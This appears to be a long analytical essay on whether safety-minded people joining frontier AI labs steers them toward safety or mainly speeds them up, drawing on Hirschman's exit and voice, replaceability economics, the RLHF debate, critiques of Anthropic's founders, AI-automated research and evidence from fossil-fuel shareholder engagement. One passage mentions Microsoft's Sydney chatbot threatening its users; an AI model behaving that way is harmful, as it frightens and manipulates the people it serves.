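# Does working inside frontier AI labs make them safer or mainly speed them up?

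## Inside influence on AI labs and the argument for it

Inside influence means trying to change an AI lab as an employee, investor or board member. The most important attempts are at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Many people who seek influence there think advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity. They join or invest anyway because they expect someone to build the technology regardless, and they hope to make the builders more careful. Critics reply that these people mostly speed up the labs and make them more respectable.

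Fear of AI played a part in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and distrust of existing labs led people to start new ones. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started DeepMind in 2010, and Legg soon afterwards described AI as the century's greatest risk. Some early investors, including the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, shared his worry. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, which gave other worried people a reason to start a rival. In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that stopping AI was almost certainly impossible, and that "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first", according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind AI dictatorship revealed in emails from 2016*. The two helped to found OpenAI as a nonprofit that December. According to OpenAI (2024), Musk gave it less than $45 million and other donors gave more than $90 million.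 A group of OpenAI staff left, partly over safety, and founded Anthropic in 2021. They expected AI to matter as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions, and Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) states that they "aren't confident it will go well". Musk later set up another AI company, xAI. Paige Hagy (2023) reported in *Fortune* that by July 2023 Musk and Altman agreed that AI could wipe out humanity and were racing each other to build a superintelligent one.

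### Routes of influence

Technical staff work most directly on the models. Some study alignment, or how to get an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. Others study how models reach their answers, or guard the weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy a model. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from a career-advice nonprofit, argues for doing such work inside a lab because staff can get stronger models, more computing power and better-informed colleagues than outsiders can.

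Managers decide how much computing power a safety team gets and when a model is ready for release. They also write responsible scaling policies, a lab's published rules on what safety conditions must be met before it develops models further or releases them. Junior employees rarely make these decisions, though they can complain, blow the whistle or resign.

A board can overrule managers, at least formally. In a November 2015 email that OpenAI later published, Altman planned for the company's bylaws to require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might compromise the safety of humanity. Researchers' employment contracts would refer to the rule. Investors can bargain for votes, a board seat or a hearing with the chief executive, though labs also use the money from new shares to buy chips.

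### Voice, exit and loyalty

Someone on any of these routes who comes to object to the company can leave or can stay and argue. The economist Albert Hirschman called these responses exit and voice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). A customer exits by buying elsewhere, an employee by resigning, and a shareholder by selling. Voice means staying to press for change, by anything from a quiet word with a manager to open revolt. When people leave, managers learn that something is wrong but often not what. People who stay can explain the problem, but this takes effort and works only if somebody in charge has a reason to listen.

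The fear that people will leave often provides that reason. A manager who ignores a complaint from someone who can leave risks losing that person's work or money. But voice weakens when leaving is too easy. Hirschman began from the Nigerian railway, which kept performing badly even though lorries competed with it for freight. The shippers who cared most about service, and would have complained loudest, had switched to lorries, and the railway could bear the lost revenue because it had public money. So voice works best when people can leave but do not do so at the first disappointment, and when their leaving hurts the organisation.

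Loyalty delays exit because a loyal member hopes to put things right from within. This gives the organisation time to recover and the member a motive to speak up. A loyal member's threat to leave may also carry more weight, because everyone knows how much they would rather stay. But managers can safely ignore someone so loyal that they will never leave.

Hirschman's theory covers organisations that produce a public evil, a harm that members can't escape by resigning because it falls on insiders and outsiders alike. He had in mind American officials who disliked the Vietnam War but stayed in government. Such an official can always reason that policy would be worse without them. That reasoning feels stronger as the policy gets worse, so it never seems like the right time to resign. A researcher who thinks a lab may cause a catastrophe is in the same position, because resigning would not protect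 them from it.

Hirschman later decided that he had underrated voice in the book. He had assumed that people generally lose nothing by leaving unless they feel loyalty, while voice takes time, effort and perhaps money. He now thought that in some situations this burden becomes a benefit. The assumption about exit also fails for lab staff, because much of their pay comes as shares that they receive only if they stay. 80,000 Hours warns that some people therefore leave later than they think they should.

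### Steering and acceleration

Whether a person inside a lab does any good depends on two quantities, steering and acceleration. Steering is a change the insider causes in what the lab does that lowers risk. Acceleration is how much sooner more capable AI arrives because of someone's work or money. Both are measured against what would have happened if the person or money had gone elsewhere.

The same hire can both steer a lab and accelerate it. Suppose a lab hires an engineer to improve reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which people judge a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. Her work steers the lab by making the model refuse dangerous requests that it would otherwise have met. It also accelerates the lab, because the model follows instructions better, more customers pay for it, and the lab spends the money on building a larger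 successor sooner. 80,000 Hours cites this method as a real case of the problem because it has helped people control models and has arguably sped up the whole field.

Steering and acceleration come in different units, so weighing one against the other takes a conversion rate. Write *s* for the drop in the chance of catastrophe that the engineer's steering brings about, *a* for the months by which she brings capable AI forward, and *c* for the extra chance of catastrophe that each lost month adds. Write *o* for the drop in risk that she could have achieved in her best job outside. Joining the lab is the better choice when

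*s* − (*a* × *c*) > *o*

As an illustration with invented numbers, if each lost month adds 0.1 percentage points to the risk and the engineer brings AI forward by one day, her acceleration adds about 0.003 percentage points. Her steering has to make up for that and for whatever good she would have done elsewhere.

Nobody has measured *c*, and people disagree about its sign. 80,000 Hours gives two reasons why faster progress might sometimes lower risk. If research slows while the world's stock of chips keeps growing, a delay now may lead to a quicker and more dangerous jump later. An unusually careful lab that moves fast might also keep less careful ones from entering the field. 80,000 Hours still advises, as a rule of thumb, against work that mainly accelerates progress towards AI powerful enough to transform society. That seems the right default, since both reasons depend on forecasts that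 could easily be wrong, while faster progress fairly directly reduces the time available for safety work.

### The argument in four premises

The argument for inside influence runs as follows:

1. The insider adds little speed, because others would do the job anyway.
2. Insiders change what the lab does, and not only what it says.
3. Insiders keep their own judgement while they work there.
4. The risk that insiders remove exceeds the risk they add, and the same effort would not do more outside.

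In the inequality, premise 1 keeps *a* small. Premise 2 supports *s* with evidence, and the best evidence here is a change that makes the company give up revenue, speed, computing power or freedom of action. A published statement or a distant target is weaker evidence, because a lab can issue one for its own reasons and lose nothing. Premise 3 is needed because influence takes years to acquire, and in that time the insider may be captured, which means coming to serve the company's interests out of dependence on it rather than for better reasons. Premise 4 is the inequality itself, with the outside option included.

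The premises are in tension. If an equally good candidate would take the job, that candidate would presumably do much of the safety work as well, so the insider would neither speed the lab up nor make it safer. The argument needs someone with ordinary skill at making models stronger but unusual judgement about when to hold them back. Such people may well exist, and a lab choosing between two able engineers may not know or care that only one of them would object to an unsafe release.

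Hirschman's point about threats makes the difficulty worse, because an employee whom the lab could replace within a week has little to threaten it with. The employees with the strongest voice are those the lab would find hardest to replace, and they are probably also the ones who speed it up most. A departing safety researcher may have a different kind of leverage, because the lab fears the publicity more than the lost labour. But that leverage depends on a public reputation, which most new hires do not have.

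### Three positions on taking the job

80,000 Hours answers that "it's complicated" and sorts jobs by their main effect. It thinks suitable people should consider safety research, some governance work, designing release policies, and information security. It recommends avoiding most other jobs, from scaling up models to sales, fundraising and human resources, unless the applicant trusts the lab's leadership enough to "feel awesome" about the company as a force for good.

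This advice applies premise 4, that the risk removed exceeds the risk added, to one job at a time. On this view, protecting a powerful model from thieves is useful no matter how responsible the company is, so a security engineer can help without persuading management of anything. That makes the case stronger than one that depends on changing the company's course. 80,000 Hours rejects premise 1. It thinks someone who gets an offer would probably do the work better than the runner-up, which is bad if the work is harmful. It takes the threat to premise 3 seriously and advises readers to keep friends and savings outside the company and to be ready to quit.

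80,000 Hours has become less optimistic about premise 2, that insiders change what labs do. In the original version of its guide, from June 2023, it listed the chance to shape a lab's governance, security and standards among the main advantages of working there. It also thought that many jobs advancing AI capabilities, especially junior ones, would do no harm. In the August 2024 revision, it dropped that advantage and warned that a wish to influence a company's culture or decisions "probably shouldn't be a big reason" to join. It now judged that the overwhelming majority of lab jobs probably speed up progress towards the systems the labs are aiming at. When it reposted *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* after the revision, it said that the intervening year's events had made it more concerned about working for these companies. The revised guide cites the failed attempt by OpenAI's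 board to dismiss Altman in late 2023 and the resignations of safety staff from OpenAI the next spring. It still credits Anthropic with one success, a 2023 responsible scaling policy that seems to have led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar documents.

In September 2026 the guide's verdict was still "it's complicated". It listed its last substantial update as August 2024, so its assessment of the companies is more than two years old. 80,000 Hours now puts more weight on AI in general, however. In July 2026 it stopped advertising mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change. *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) explains that AI progress that year had convinced the organisation that work on AI now had far more expected impact. The change favoured AI over other causes, but it did not favour lab jobs over other work on AI.

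80,000 Hours has become more urgent in its advice to people already inside labs. Its *What should you do next?*, also from 2026, tells frontier lab staff that they have "rare expertise and influence that may disappear soon". It gives three examples from OpenAI. Current employees raised concerns about the company's political activities and won what the organisation calls meaningful clarifications and commitments. Jade Leung, once OpenAI's governance lead, is now chief technology officer of the UK government's AI Security Institute. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former policy researcher, co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast. Leung and Kokotajlo did this work after leaving OpenAI, so only the first example shows anyone changing a lab from within.

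80,000 Hours also discloses that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded its largest funder, Coefficient Giving, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

*Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) is the fullest account of one person's decision to join a lab. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, had spent almost seven years at the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, much of it working on the danger from advanced AI. He went to Anthropic in November 2025 to help write the constitution that describes the character and conduct the company wants its AI model, Claude, to have. *Joe Carlsmith*, a profile by the research organisation Forethought, still lists this as his job in 2026.

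Carlsmith joined Anthropic even though he thinks the kind of technology it builds has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future. He thinks no developer has an adequate plan for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human abilities, and he would support a well-designed global halt until people understand how to build it safely. The only justification he finds viable for trying to build superintelligence now is that someone else will do so anyway. This is premise 1 applied to a company instead of an employee.

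Carlsmith's case depends mostly on premise 4. A frontier lab can do safety research on the strongest models and publish it, show the public what frightening AI behaviour looks like, and argue for regulation with an authority that outsiders lack. He thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do these things, and that their value currently outweighs the harm it does by adding to the race. He feels worse about the field when he imagines it without Anthropic, though he adds that a fair comparison must include what its staff would be doing instead. He also thinks someone can do good work inside an institution that does harm overall, and believes he knows people who do.

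Carlsmith claims less for premise 2. He is wary of any story in which Anthropic does the right thing at a crippling cost to its business. He also grants that a person who joins an institution should expect, as a first approximation, to strengthen whatever it is already doing. His own job doesn't require Anthropic to change course, since the company wants a constitution for its own purposes and he hopes to make it a better one. He acknowledges the main objection, that most of the danger from misaligned AI may come from systems that disobey such a document, in which case improving it would help little. He gives this objection some weight but still thinks the work is worth trying.

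On premise 3, Carlsmith arranged before joining that he would need the company's approval only for public writing about his work there. He says he would see it as a strong reason to leave if the job kept him from roughly the public writing he wants to do. He has accepted shares for the time being and acknowledges the conflict of interest. These precautions depend on Carlsmith himself noticing when his judgement has shifted, which capture would make harder.

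Several promising software engineers have asked Joe Rogero, who writes about AI risk, whether they should work at a frontier lab. He always says no, and he published that answer in 2025. He argues that a frontier lab's main product is research that hastens superhuman machines, and that no lab is on course to make those machines safe. He advises against safety jobs too, because he thinks most safety work at labs either makes the next model easier to sell or gives the company an excuse to keep scaling.

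Rogero mainly disputes premise 2. He argues that to steer a lab, a newcomer would have to win an influential post, avoid capture, push the organisation against its economic incentives and then survive the backlash. He thinks safety-minded people have already tried this and lost, and points to how many of them have left OpenAI. He doubts that a planned whistleblower would do much better. He expects labs to keep the most alarming information among senior staff, a whistleblower gets only one chance before the company moves them away from sensitive work, and the danger may never produce a single sign that outsiders recognise. He also disputes premise 4, because he thinks that policy and technical governance need people more urgently and that policymakers are more open to persuasion than engineers assume.

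This is a strong case against joining a lab to redirect it, but a weaker case against every job there. Rogero credits Anthropic and Google DeepMind with landmark safety research, but argues that labs will also use such findings to build stronger models and that one more researcher will not substantially improve the odds. But an improvement does not have to be substantial to matter. In a world of eight billion people, lowering the chance of extinction from 20 per cent to 19.99 per cent would save 800,000 lives in expectation. A researcher who raises the chance by the same amount by speeding up a lab does equal harm. With stakes this large, effects far too small to observe directly can determine whether a job is good or bad.

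Carlsmith and Rogero largely agree about the danger and about how unready the labs are for it, but they disagree about whether good work inside a lab can outweigh what the lab does with that work. On premise 1, each side takes the view one would expect from the other. Rogero, who thinks everyone should refuse to work at the labs, accepts that a new engineer may well not speed up progress, because someone else would have done the job equally well. 80,000 Hours, which recommends lab jobs to some of its readers, thinks the replacement would probably have been worse at the job.

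## How much an extra employee speeds up a lab

Premise 1, that an insider adds little speed because others would do the job anyway, depends on her replaceability, which is the share of her contribution that would have happened without her. This can range from zero, where everything she does is extra, to 100 per cent, where she doesn't speed up the lab at all. Most jobs fall somewhere in between, though people arguing about lab jobs often assume one extreme or the other.

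A worker can speed up AI development even if the lab could have replaced her, though defenders of lab jobs sometimes assume she adds nothing. The runner-up for her job may go to a rival lab, or her own lab may hire them both, since a company short of researchers rarely has a fixed number of posts. She may also do the same work sooner. Paul Christiano, who led early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI, discussed this effect in the comments on his post *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023). A reader had argued that if others would have developed the method anyway, Christiano's work on it had made no difference. Christiano replied that doing things sooner matters a lot, and that in most of science and engineering this is "the main kind of effect that anything has".

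Critics make the opposite mistake when they count every hire as one extra worker. Some of the candidates a new hire beats to the job will end up outside the frontier labs, so the labs lose the work they would have done.

### From one hire to four hours

A standard piece of labour economics gives the figure in between. Suppose for now that researchers are interchangeable and that the frontier labs together employ *L* of them. Let *D* be the percentage by which the labs expand hiring when pay falls by 1 per cent, and *S* the percentage by which the number of people willing to work there shrinks. Economists call these the elasticities of demand and supply. Now one more person becomes willing to work at a lab. Pay falls by a tiny fraction *x*, so the labs create *D* × *L* × *x* extra jobs, while *S* × *L* × *x* other people drop out. The extra jobs must equal the newcomer minus the dropouts:

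*D* × *L* × *x* = 1 − (*S* × *L* × *x*)

It follows that *L* × *x* = 1/(*D* + *S*), and that the number of extra jobs is

*D* / (*D* + *S*)

If *D* is 1 and *S* is 0.5, one more willing worker raises employment by 0.67 of a worker, and her replaceability is the remaining 0.33. A lab may raise its hiring bar instead of cutting pay, but the effect is much the same. If the labs would employ the same number of people whatever the pay, *D* is zero and she adds nobody. Higher pay can't quickly produce more of the senior researchers whom labs try to poach from one another, so *S* for them is probably close to zero and each of them adds nearly a whole worker.

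This estimate of the time saved assumes that all the extra labour goes to one lab with 2,000 researchers, and that the lab's pace of progress is proportional to the square root of its research labour. Doubling the staff would then raise the pace by only 41 per cent, because people duplicate one another's work and wait for the same chips. An extra 0.67 of a worker adds 0.033 per cent to the lab's labour, which raises its pace by about 0.017 per cent. Over three years, or 26,280 hours, the lab would reach the same point roughly 4 hours sooner.

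All of these inputs are assumptions, and the answer moves with them:

| Assumption changed | Hours gained over three years |
|---|---|
| None | 4.4 |
| Nobody else responds to pay (*S* = 0) | 6.6 |
| Elasticities swapped (*D* = 0.5, *S* = 1) | 2.2 |
| 10,000 researchers instead of 2,000 | 0.9 |
| Lab adds chips in step with staff (power of 1) | 8.8 |

The power of 0.5 has some support. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research computing power to the power 0.45. A power of 0.55 would give a speed-up of nearly five hours. But better software is only part of AI progress, perhaps 60 to 80 per cent according to *My picture of the present in AI*, which reduces the speed-up to between three and four hours. If the lab is well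 behind the leader, speeding it up by a few hours may not make the most capable AI arrive any sooner.

So premise 1 looks about right for an ordinary hire, though whether four hours of speedup is small depends on how it compares with the good she does. The premise looks worse for anyone who advises many people. If 200 people take lab jobs because of the same argument, the same assumptions give about five weeks of speedup.

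### Inventors, founders and chips

Four hours is an average and may not match any individual researcher's contribution. If one researcher in a thousand had an idea that brought the field forward by six months, and the other 999 contributed nothing, the average would still be about four hours.

Single ideas seem to have sped up AI progress. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines models' scores on many tests, and Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score had grown almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before. The change came in April 2024, roughly when labs began to build reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist points out that this was really a change at OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed a similar doubling of pace only in late 2025.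 If both changes had the same cause, an important idea took over a year to have its full effect at a well-staffed competitor, and an inventor who gives a lab such an idea may speed up that lab by months.

Such inventors are rare. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes most progress as incremental, with ideas that change the whole approach arriving years apart. Still, *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes a statement in which Anthropic credited the gains it could identify in Claude Mythos Preview, one of its 2026 models, to human research, not to help from AI. Anthropic would not publish the details because they were too sensitive. A job applicant usually can't know whether she will be one of these inventors, but a researcher with a record of important discoveries should not assume she is average.

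The calculation also doesn't fit founders, because they add demand for researchers instead of supply. By the same algebra, a new lab that wants one more researcher raises total employment by *S*/(*D* + *S*), or 0.33 in the example, and takes the other 0.67 from its rivals. The 0.33 leaves out the money and chips that founders bring in (though investors' money is also replaceable to some degree) and the competitive pressure they put on every other lab.

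A shortage of computing power, by contrast, limits how much an extra employee speeds up a lab. Researchers have to test their ideas on chips, and if the chips are already busy, an extra person mostly lengthens the queue. But recent evidence suggests that AI progress has not come mainly from larger training runs, which makes this argument less reassuring for lab employees. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in models' capabilities in recent years. According to his *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. If better methods matter more than bigger training runs, so do the people who find them, and premise 1 becomes harder to defend for research jobs.

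Two things limit this effect. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. And better methods need not come from rare talent. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han trained models using different combinations of each year's published training methods and public data. They found that between 2019 and 2025, better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model design and training methods made it only 3.7 times as efficient. They tested only small models, and only the stage at which a model learns to predict text. But if their result holds at larger scales, much of the progress has come from collecting and filtering data, which many competent engineers could do.

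### Safety work that also improves the product

The hire discussed so far works on making models more capable. Safety researchers can speed up a lab too, and the longest argument about this concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback. Christiano and others at OpenAI developed it for language models as a safety technique, and it later helped make ChatGPT a usable product.

Christiano defends the work mainly by arguing that researchers can't get far with harder alignment problems until they have put the simple solutions into practice. More ambitious schemes, such as having AI systems debate in front of a human judge, need the same basic methods for learning from people's judgements. He thinks the work sped up AI only slightly. He argues that training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that the more useful human feedback became, the more certain it was that somebody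 would adopt it. He also thinks that holding it back would have led people to underestimate AI for longer and then scale it up more abruptly.

His "wild" guess is that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, which included some early training of language models, put him among the top 100 people accelerating AI but not the top 10. He thinks he sped up progress by a few tenths of a per cent in those years and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. That is more than fifteen times the four-hour effect of an average hire, and he grants that it is a big acceleration in some sense.

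Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thought the harm was far greater. In the comments on Christiano's post, he argued that human feedback was almost the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and the earlier GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had done as much for AI research as about $10 billion of investment. He also disputed that others would soon have done the same, because no other lab focused on capabilities had set up its own version by then except Anthropic, which employed many of the same people.

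Christiano answered that ChatGPT succeeded mostly because it was an easy-to-use chatbot and the public had not noticed how good language models had become. He thought people would have found out anyway, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4. He called replaceability "a huge correction term" and preferred to ask how many dollars of investment ChatGPT had moved forward, and by how long.

Their estimates turned out to be closer than their opening positions suggested. Habryka was counting $10 billion out of a total of $200 billion to $500 billion a year, which matches the 2 to 5 per cent increase Christiano was happy to accept. Christiano guessed that without the ChatGPT release, advanced AI would have come one to four weeks later. Habryka said eight to sixteen weeks, because he thought the new money was aimed more directly at general AI and that ChatGPT might have set off a race between Google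 and Microsoft. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to human feedback, so on his figures that method alone brought advanced AI forward by a month or more.

Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, soon provided a rough test. It came out in February 2023 and became notorious for threatening its users. Habryka took it to have been trained with the next best method, and judged it commercially unviable. If he was right, imitation was not a close substitute for human feedback. However, he relied on guesses by the writer Gwern about how Microsoft had trained it. OpenAI's own results also favour the critics. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF* noted at the time that InstructGPT, an earlier model that OpenAI trained with human feedback, performed as well as one with about 100 times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

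Christiano probably underrated the method's commercial value, but he didn't necessarily underrate how much it sped up AI, because the more valuable a technique is, the more reason rivals have to develop it themselves. This defence also reduces the credit that safety researchers can take. If product teams would have built the method a year or two later, the safety benefit was only an extra year or two of practice with it. Researchers who don't want to trade faster AI progress for safety benefits could look for problems that product teams have no reason to solve.

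### The charge against Anthropic's founders

One commenter in the same discussion argued that human feedback was a distraction, and that the stronger complaint was that safety-minded people had helped train large language models at all. Remmelt Ellen, a critic of the labs who has supported the research programme AI Safety Camp, made that complaint at length in 2025. He argues that Anthropic's founders have been "moderate accelerationists" from the beginning, speeding up AI while giving flawed safety reasons for doing so.

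Ellen starts with the work Anthropic's founders did at OpenAI. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, co-led the team that developed GPT-2 and GPT-3, and several of his later co-founders worked with him. Ellen cites a book by the journalist Karen Hao, who reports that some colleagues wanted to scale up gradually, but Amodei insisted on training GPT-3 with all 10,000 chips in a supercomputer that Microsoft was about to deliver. In January 2020, Kaplan, Amodei and others published their scaling laws, which describe how a language model improves as its size, data and computing power grow. Ellen thinks this drew competitors' attention to the fastest route to better models.

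He then argues that nobody else would have taken that route soon. Even after GPT-3, Google's leaders rejected a proposal from their head of research, Jeff Dean, to pool the company's computing power for one giant model, and changed their minds only when ChatGPT appeared. Meta's leaders turned down similar requests. Chinese companies did not invest heavily in such models until ChatGPT showed there was a market for them. Ellen guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, and that Amodei's circle removed most of the obstacles.

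Finally, the group founded a competitor, Anthropic. It withheld its first Claude model from the public in 2022 and said in 2023 that it did not want to advance the rate of progress in capabilities. But that same year it told investors it would build a model ten times as capable as the best then available, and in 2024 it was the first to release an agent that could operate a web browser. Ellen also criticizes Anthropic's lobbying, its military work and its choice of which risks to talk about, but these complaints concern its conduct, not how much it sped up AI.

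Amodei originally argued that a careful group could get ahead and make the strongest models safe before anyone released them. Ellen says this went badly because OpenAI soon sold access to GPT-3, against Amodei's wishes. The founders' defenders have a better argument, based on what they call the hardware overhang. They worry that a delay while chips pile up leads to a more dangerous jump later. Ellen replies that the boom made Nvidia and its suppliers produce more and better chips, so early scaling helped create the surplus it was supposed to use up. Both effects are probably real, and nobody has shown which is larger.

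Ellen's claim about Google is also open to doubt. In April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT, Google announced PaLM, a language model about three times the size of GPT-3. Google was therefore already scaling up its language models, although it might not have started so soon without GPT-3 as an example. A head start of several years seems too long, but one of many months is easy to believe.

Premise 1 therefore fails for Anthropic's founders, which is unsurprising because they were both inventors and founders. Ellen goes further and thinks they shortened the time available so much that nothing they did later could compensate. That conclusion depends on giving almost no weight to technical safety research at labs, which he says he does. He also says he did not set out to write a balanced analysis. Someone who values safety research more highly could accept his whole account of the history and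 still think Anthropic has done more good than harm.

The charge also doesn't apply to people who join Anthropic today. One of Ellen's opponents grants that the company's leaders made advanced AI arrive significantly sooner, but thinks that one more worker hardly affects the timing, which the four-hour estimate supports. Ellen says his essay is probably not about people who joined later, though he asks them to consider whether they are comfortable following the people it is about.

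### When AI does the research

An ordinary hire may soon matter even less, because AI systems are taking over much of the labs' research. Anthropic says that by May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to its codebase. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's own work probably accounted for most of the change.

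Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Tadepalli attributes less than half of the speed-up to AI, reasoning that a lab with more productive researchers would also have bought them more computing power. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic simply benefited from reasoning models later than OpenAI did.

The effect of automation on the value of a human hire depends on whether AI replaces her work or multiplies it. Suppose AI gives the 2,000-person lab as much extra research labour as 6,000 more people would. If AI can do the same work as she does, her 0.67 of a worker is now added to the equivalent of 8,000 people, and the time the lab gains from hiring her falls from four hours to about one. If AI instead makes every human researcher four times as productive, she still supplies the same share of the total, and the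 lab still gains about four hours. In either case the lab now moves twice as fast, so it makes more progress in each hour gained than before.

Anthropic thinks people have an advantage over AI, for now, in choosing which problems matter and which results to trust. That suggests AI multiplies the output of researchers with good judgement and replaces those who mainly carry out other people's plans.

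AI is also taking over parts of safety research. In one of Anthropic's experiments, two human researchers spent about a week on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, and closed 23 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible results. A team of Claude agents closed 97 per cent of it, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing power. Humans chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, but the agents designed every experiment themselves. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

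A safety researcher who joins a lab to work on problems that others have already defined may therefore add little beyond what the lab's own models can do. She would add more by finding problems that nobody has thought to measure. If automation reduces how much she steers the lab towards safety and how much she speeds it up by the same proportion, her net effect stays positive or negative as before, but it becomes smaller compared with what she could do elsewhere. That favours outside work that depends on trust between people, such as persuading a government, unless AI takes that over too.

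## What shareholder engagement changed at fossil fuel companies

Premise 2, that insiders change what a company does, is hard to test at AI labs because the record is short and the labs publish little about how they make decisions. Investors who worry about climate change have tried to change fossil fuel companies for much longer, and researchers can measure the results in tonnes of carbon dioxide. Some of these investors divest, or sell their shares in protest. Others engage, which means they keep their shares and press managers through private talks, votes and formal proposals. Engagement is the shareholder's version of Hirschman's voice. Its defenders argue that keeping the shares gives investors influence they would lose by selling.

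### Green pension funds and plant emissions

The best evidence for engagement comes from US public pension funds. In *Influence without Activism*, Kahn, Matsusaka and Shu (2026) followed 5,241 industrial plants belonging to 685 listed companies from 2010 to 2021 to test whether a plant's emissions fell when green pension funds owned more of its parent company. They counted a fund as green if Democrats controlled it, judging by the party of either its trustees or the state's governor.

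Emissions from a company's plants fell by about 3 per cent over four years for each extra percentage point of its shares that green funds owned. Ownership by Republican-controlled funds had no such effect. The three economists reported the same figure in the 2023 version of the study, then titled *Divestment and Engagement*, and it has stayed the same in later revisions.

This correlation could mislead, because green funds might buy companies that are already getting cleaner. So Kahn and colleagues looked for changes in ownership that have little to do with any company's emissions. Elections are one source, because when Democrats take over a state, its pension fund turns green while still holding the same shares in companies all over the country. Rebalancing is another, because a fund that wants half its money in shares has to buy more of them after its property or private equity does well,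 regardless of the companies' emissions. When the economists replaced each fund's actual holdings with those that rebalancing would predict, the estimated fall in emissions was 3.3 to 3.6 per cent. The result also held when they controlled for the governor's party in the plant's state, in case Democratic states were regulating harder.

The economists predict a fund's holdings by scaling what it held a year earlier up or down a little. This is a weakness in the design, because much of the difference between a company with many green owners and one with few still reflects the funds' earlier choices. A further check compares each plant only with itself over time and gives a similar result, which makes the causal reading more believable.

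The effect is surprisingly large. Green funds owned only 0.9 per cent of the average company, yet the estimate implies that they lowered emissions by about 3 per cent. The average plant's emissions fell by just 1.8 per cent over four years. Nearly all of the effect seems to come from the three biggest green funds, CalPERS and CalSTRS in California and New York State's common retirement fund. An extra percentage point of ownership by these three was associated with a 5.9 per cent cut in emissions, against 0.3 per cent for the smaller funds, but the two kinds of ownership are too closely correlated to separate their effects cleanly.

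Kahn and colleagues think managers were responding to what they knew their big owners wanted. Green ownership didn't bring more environmental proposals, and green funds didn't consistently vote against management. Emissions of lead, ammonia and other pollutants that investors rarely mention didn't fall, which suggests that managers were responding to specific wishes. Still, nobody observed the conversations between managers and investors. In a 2024 summary for the Cato Institute, the economists wrote that adversarial pressure had probably also played some part.

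The study's main limitation for oil companies is that its emissions data cover only greenhouse gases from large plants in the United States. They exclude emissions from burning the fuel a company sells, which make up most of the emissions from oil and gas. A company could run cleaner refineries while pumping more oil, and this would count as an improvement in the data. The party label is also a rough measure of greenness, since a Democratic governor in Alabama may care less about carbon than one in California.

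The companies also seem to have cut emissions mainly by producing less. Among power stations whose emissions fell, electricity output fell almost exactly in proportion. This comparison covers all such stations, whoever owned them, so it doesn't prove that green owners caused the cuts in output. If customers keep using as much electricity, another station has to supply it, and the net cut in emissions depends on how much that station emits. Kahn and colleagues found no sign that green owners led companies to patent more clean technology.

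### The largest investor coalition

Climate Action 100+ is a far bigger and more public effort. It began in December 2017 with 225 investors and had more than 700 by 2023. Their average combined stake in the target companies rose from 4 per cent to 19.5 per cent over those years, partly because BlackRock and other giant asset managers joined in 2020. The coalition asked companies to make their boards responsible for climate risk, to set emissions targets in line with the Paris Agreement, and to disclose more.

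Hastreiter (2025), in *Can investor coalitions drive corporate climate action?*, compared the coalition's target companies with other large emitters in the same industries, before and after its launch in 2017. If the coalition made a difference, its targets' carbon intensity (emissions per unit of physical output, such as a tonne of steel) should have fallen relative to that of the other companies. For oil and gas companies, he included emissions from burning the fuel they sell, which fills the main gap in the pension fund study.

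The target companies did not cut their carbon intensity more than other companies did. The estimated effect was 0.00 standard deviations (a measure of how widely companies in an industry differ), with a margin of error of about 0.1 either way. The target companies also did not discuss climate noticeably more in their annual reports. Their emissions targets were no more ambitious for 2025, but were more ambitious for 2035 and 2050, by 0.30 and 0.66 standard deviations respectively.

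Even that success came mainly from companies that investors had handpicked. The coalition chose its first 100 companies by a fixed rule, taking the biggest listed emitters, and a company could not opt in or out. Six months later it added 61 more, including Walmart and BMW, without publishing a rule for choosing them. In this second group, targets for 2050 became more ambitious by 1.16 standard deviations. In the first group they rose by 0.42, which is barely distinguishable from zero, and the 2035 targets showed no detectable change.

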